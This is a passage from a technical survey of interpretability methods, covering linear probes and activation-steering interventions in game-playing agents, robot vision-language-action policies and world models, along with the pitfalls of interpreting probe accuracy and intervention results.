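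In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test of this kind on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe predicted how much of the task remained, with an R² of 0.95. They then swapped the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The probe's predictions hardly changed, even though progress with the pear doesn't count towards the task with the apple, so its predictions probably depended on the images alone.

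A second probe, trained on data that included swapped instructions labeled as no progress, did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. It also used a later layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training data. The probe may simply detect that the instruction and the scene don't match.

### Value probes in Sokoban and Pong

Value is especially easy to confuse with other variables because anything that helps or hinders the agent is correlated with it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict their Sokoban agent's value output, partly to find out whether the agent compares the values of different plans. Probes on a whole layer had an R² of 0.977 to 0.997 across layers. Probes on activations averaged over all the squares did almost as well, at 0.952 to 0.995, but probes on single squares reached only 0.41 to 0.79.

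The researchers think the first two kinds of probe are probably counting the squares the agent will step on. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so the length of the remaining route almost determines the value. Their other probes had shown that the activations at each square encode whether the agent will step there. If a weighted sum of those activations is 1 for squares on the route and 0 for the rest, its average over the 100 squares is the count divided by 100. A probe on the averages can therefore predict value even if the agent does not evaluate plans. Testing this explanation would require levels where the count does not closely predict the value, such as levels that the agent is about to fail.

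Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used probes trained without labels to look for value in agents that play Pong against each other. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the value of a moment should have opposite signs for the two players. The training loss penalized a probe if its outputs for the two players' viewpoints didn't cancel, and a second term kept it from always outputting 0.

In the policy network, these probes found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Like value, both quantities reverse when the viewpoint changes, so a probe that tracks either one can reach as low a loss as a probe that tracks value. Supervised probes trained on the value network's output appeared to find value in the policy network, but the researchers judged this only from visualizations, without computing scores. Value was also hard to separate from the ball's position because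 the agents' value estimates stayed close to even until the ball had passed a player.

### Robots that encode an instruction and don't follow it

Even a probe that finds exactly the right variable doesn't show that the agent acts on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested four robot policies, including π0.5, in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). In many robot datasets, a scene almost always comes with the same target object, so a policy can learn to ignore which object the instruction names. The researchers kept each scene the same and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach.

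In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and another policy, GR00T N1.7, in 94.2%. Yet linear probes on these two policies recovered the requested object almost perfectly. The instruction also had some influence on behavior, since replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% in the same simulated scenes.

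The probes used the average of the activations at the instruction's words, and the instructions differed only in the name of the object. The probes could therefore succeed by recognizing that name, as a probe on the raw text could have done. Their success shows that the name was still present in this part of the network, but not whether it reached the part that generates movements. Probing that part would help to locate the failure. Jiang and colleagues estimate from the network's attention weights that the instruction contributed less to the actions than the dominant visual or state inputs did, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

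### How an intervention works

Bush and colleagues' interventions in Sokoban tested whether the agent used what the probes read. When a probe predicts a number, the researcher can also calculate how large the edit should be. Suppose the agent is in column 5, the goal is in column 8 of the same row, and the probe correctly predicts 8. The researcher wants the activations to encode column 2 instead, a change of Δ = −6. Adding a multiple of w to h changes the prediction by that multiple of w·w = ‖w‖², so the edit is

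h′ = h + (Δ/‖w‖²)·w.

This is the shortest edit that changes the probe's prediction by Δ. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations h′, and the agent chooses a move. If the agent uses this encoding of the goal's column, it should now go left instead of right. The researcher repeats the edit in many states and counts how often the move changes as predicted.

The next step is to repeat the procedure with random directions, scaled to the same length as the original edit, |Δ|/‖w‖. With 128 activations, a random edit typically changes the probe's prediction by about 1/√128, or 9%, of Δ. If random edits send the agent left as often as the original edit does, the original edit probably worked by disrupting the network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares each probe direction with three random ones and counts the states in which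 the probe direction has a larger effect than all three. By chance, this would happen in a quarter of the states.

A more specific control changes everything except the variable. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned from reward to find cheese in mazes. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

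A probe can predict a variable well even if editing that variable has little effect. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the probe for the direction in which boxes will move had an F1 score of 0.86, and edits made with it had the intended effect in 49% of cases. The probe for which box the agent will move next had an F1 score of 0.74, but edits made with it worked in only 5.5% of cases.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports a similar mismatch in a network trained on solved puzzles. By the last step, linear probes were about 90% accurate at predicting properties such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules. Removing the probes' directions from the activations affected the answers about as much as removing random directions. The network depended on its high-level state, since erasing all of that state at every step cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points.

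### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang's study of two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, used both baselines and interventions. IRIS turns each game frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The table gives the R² of linear probes for Breakout at each model's best layer.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
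|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, the R² for the ball's position was 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, raw pixels predict the paddle and the score as well as the models do, so those results show little about the models. The results for the ball are better evidence that the models made something easier to decode. But the negative baselines, including about −0.5 for shuffled labels, suggest overfitting, so the true gap between the models and the baselines is probably smaller than it looks.

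Zhang then shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along each probe's direction and measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was about 0.97 for the paddle and for both of the ball's coordinates. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

However, almost any direction would pass this test. For small shifts of size α, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to α² along any direction that affects the output. For evenly spaced values of α from 0 upward, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), which is also about 0.97. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A change in token probabilities also doesn't show that the ball moved in the predicted frame.

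At a shift of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But a shift of the same length in the activations may correspond to a much larger movement for the paddle than for the ball. A stronger test would move the encoded ball a set distance to the left and measure where it appears in the next frame.

### Why an intervention can fail

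A failed intervention doesn't prove that the agent ignores the variable. The edit may have the wrong strength. Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak edits could have no effect and strong ones could make the agent act at random. They also edited only one square at a time, so the activations at other squares may still have encoded the old plan.

The network may hold a second copy of the variable. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to draw the agent to a chosen square by editing the channels that tracked the cheese. The average probability of the moves along the direct path to that square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that they had not found.

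Later layers may also recompute the variable from the input. Bhardwaj and colleagues increased the encoded task progress at the first layer of π0.5. Probes on later layers showed no increase, and the robot's actions didn't become like those from later in the task. Perhaps the later layers estimated progress from other information in the images, in which case an edit at a later layer might have worked.

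An edit can also push the activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods do this (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). It is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later unit computes max(0, x − 10), and x never exceeds 6 in normal play. An edit that raises x to 12 switches on a unit that is otherwise inactive. This could prevent the predicted behavior, or produce it through a pathway the agent never normally uses, so even a successful intervention can mislead. Keeping edits within the range of the recorded activations reduces the risk, although individually normal values can still form an abnormal combination.

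Finally, a probe with a low loss may still give a poor direction for steering. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared least squares with ridge regression on a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a hidden three-state process. The least-squares probe had a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the ridge probe. Yet steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect on the output, while steering with the ridge probe mostly had the predicted effect. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because least squares also had the lower error on held-out data.

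Their explanation uses the principal directions of the activations, along which the activations are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on each one is

(covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of samples. Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a huge weight from a slight covariance. In the earlier example of two units that held u + 0.01y and u − 0.01y, the probe needed weights of 50 and −50 to predict y. By the formula for h′, changing y by 1 then moves each unit by only 0.01, which may be too little to affect later layers.

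With a small penalty, a probe can find a faint signal that the agent doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose edits come closest to the predicted effect. The researcher should then measure that effect again on states that weren't used to choose the penalty.

### Do probe scores predict performance?

Agents that encode a task's variables well might learn the task faster. de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, found this pattern in agents that slide the eight tiles of a scrambled picture into place. After training, the researchers froze each agent's image encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the tiles' positions. Agents with more accurate probes had generally needed fewer training steps to reach 80% success, with a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and number of steps.

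Much of this correlation probably comes from the number of pictures used in training, which ranged from 1 to 50. With more pictures, the probes were less accurate and the agents learned more slowly. In the published averages for 11 training methods, the correlation is weaker when the number of pictures is held fixed, at about −0.4 for one picture, −0.3 for five and −0.6 for ten. With five pictures, probe accuracy was 96.4% for PPO and 97.6% for SAC, another standard algorithm, but PPO needed 7.8 million steps and SAC only 0.9 million.

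The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The probes measured the encoders after training, so learning to solve the puzzle may have improved the encoding, rather than a good encoding speeding up learning.

Other researchers have probed encoders before training agents on top of them, which avoids this problem. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) reports rank correlations with the agents' later game scores of 0.73 for probes that predicted actions and 0.56 for probes that predicted rewards. It adds that this may not be enough to conclude that a better probe score guarantees a better agent. In their work on light-weight probing, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 for reward probes and 0.53 for probes of the Atari state variables, on four games. Such scores can help researchers choose a promising encoder with little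 compute.

A correlation across agents doesn't show that any agent uses the variable, or that making the variable easier to decode would improve an agent's performance. The Pong agent that Anand and colleagues probed had the maximum score, although a probe on its network did no better than a probe on a random network. Conversely, LeWM's controller failed on scrambled CartPole states that an MLP probe could still decode almost perfectly.

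Better evidence comes from changing how an agent encodes a variable and then measuring the agent's reward, as Pasukonis and colleagues did with object positions in Memory Maze.
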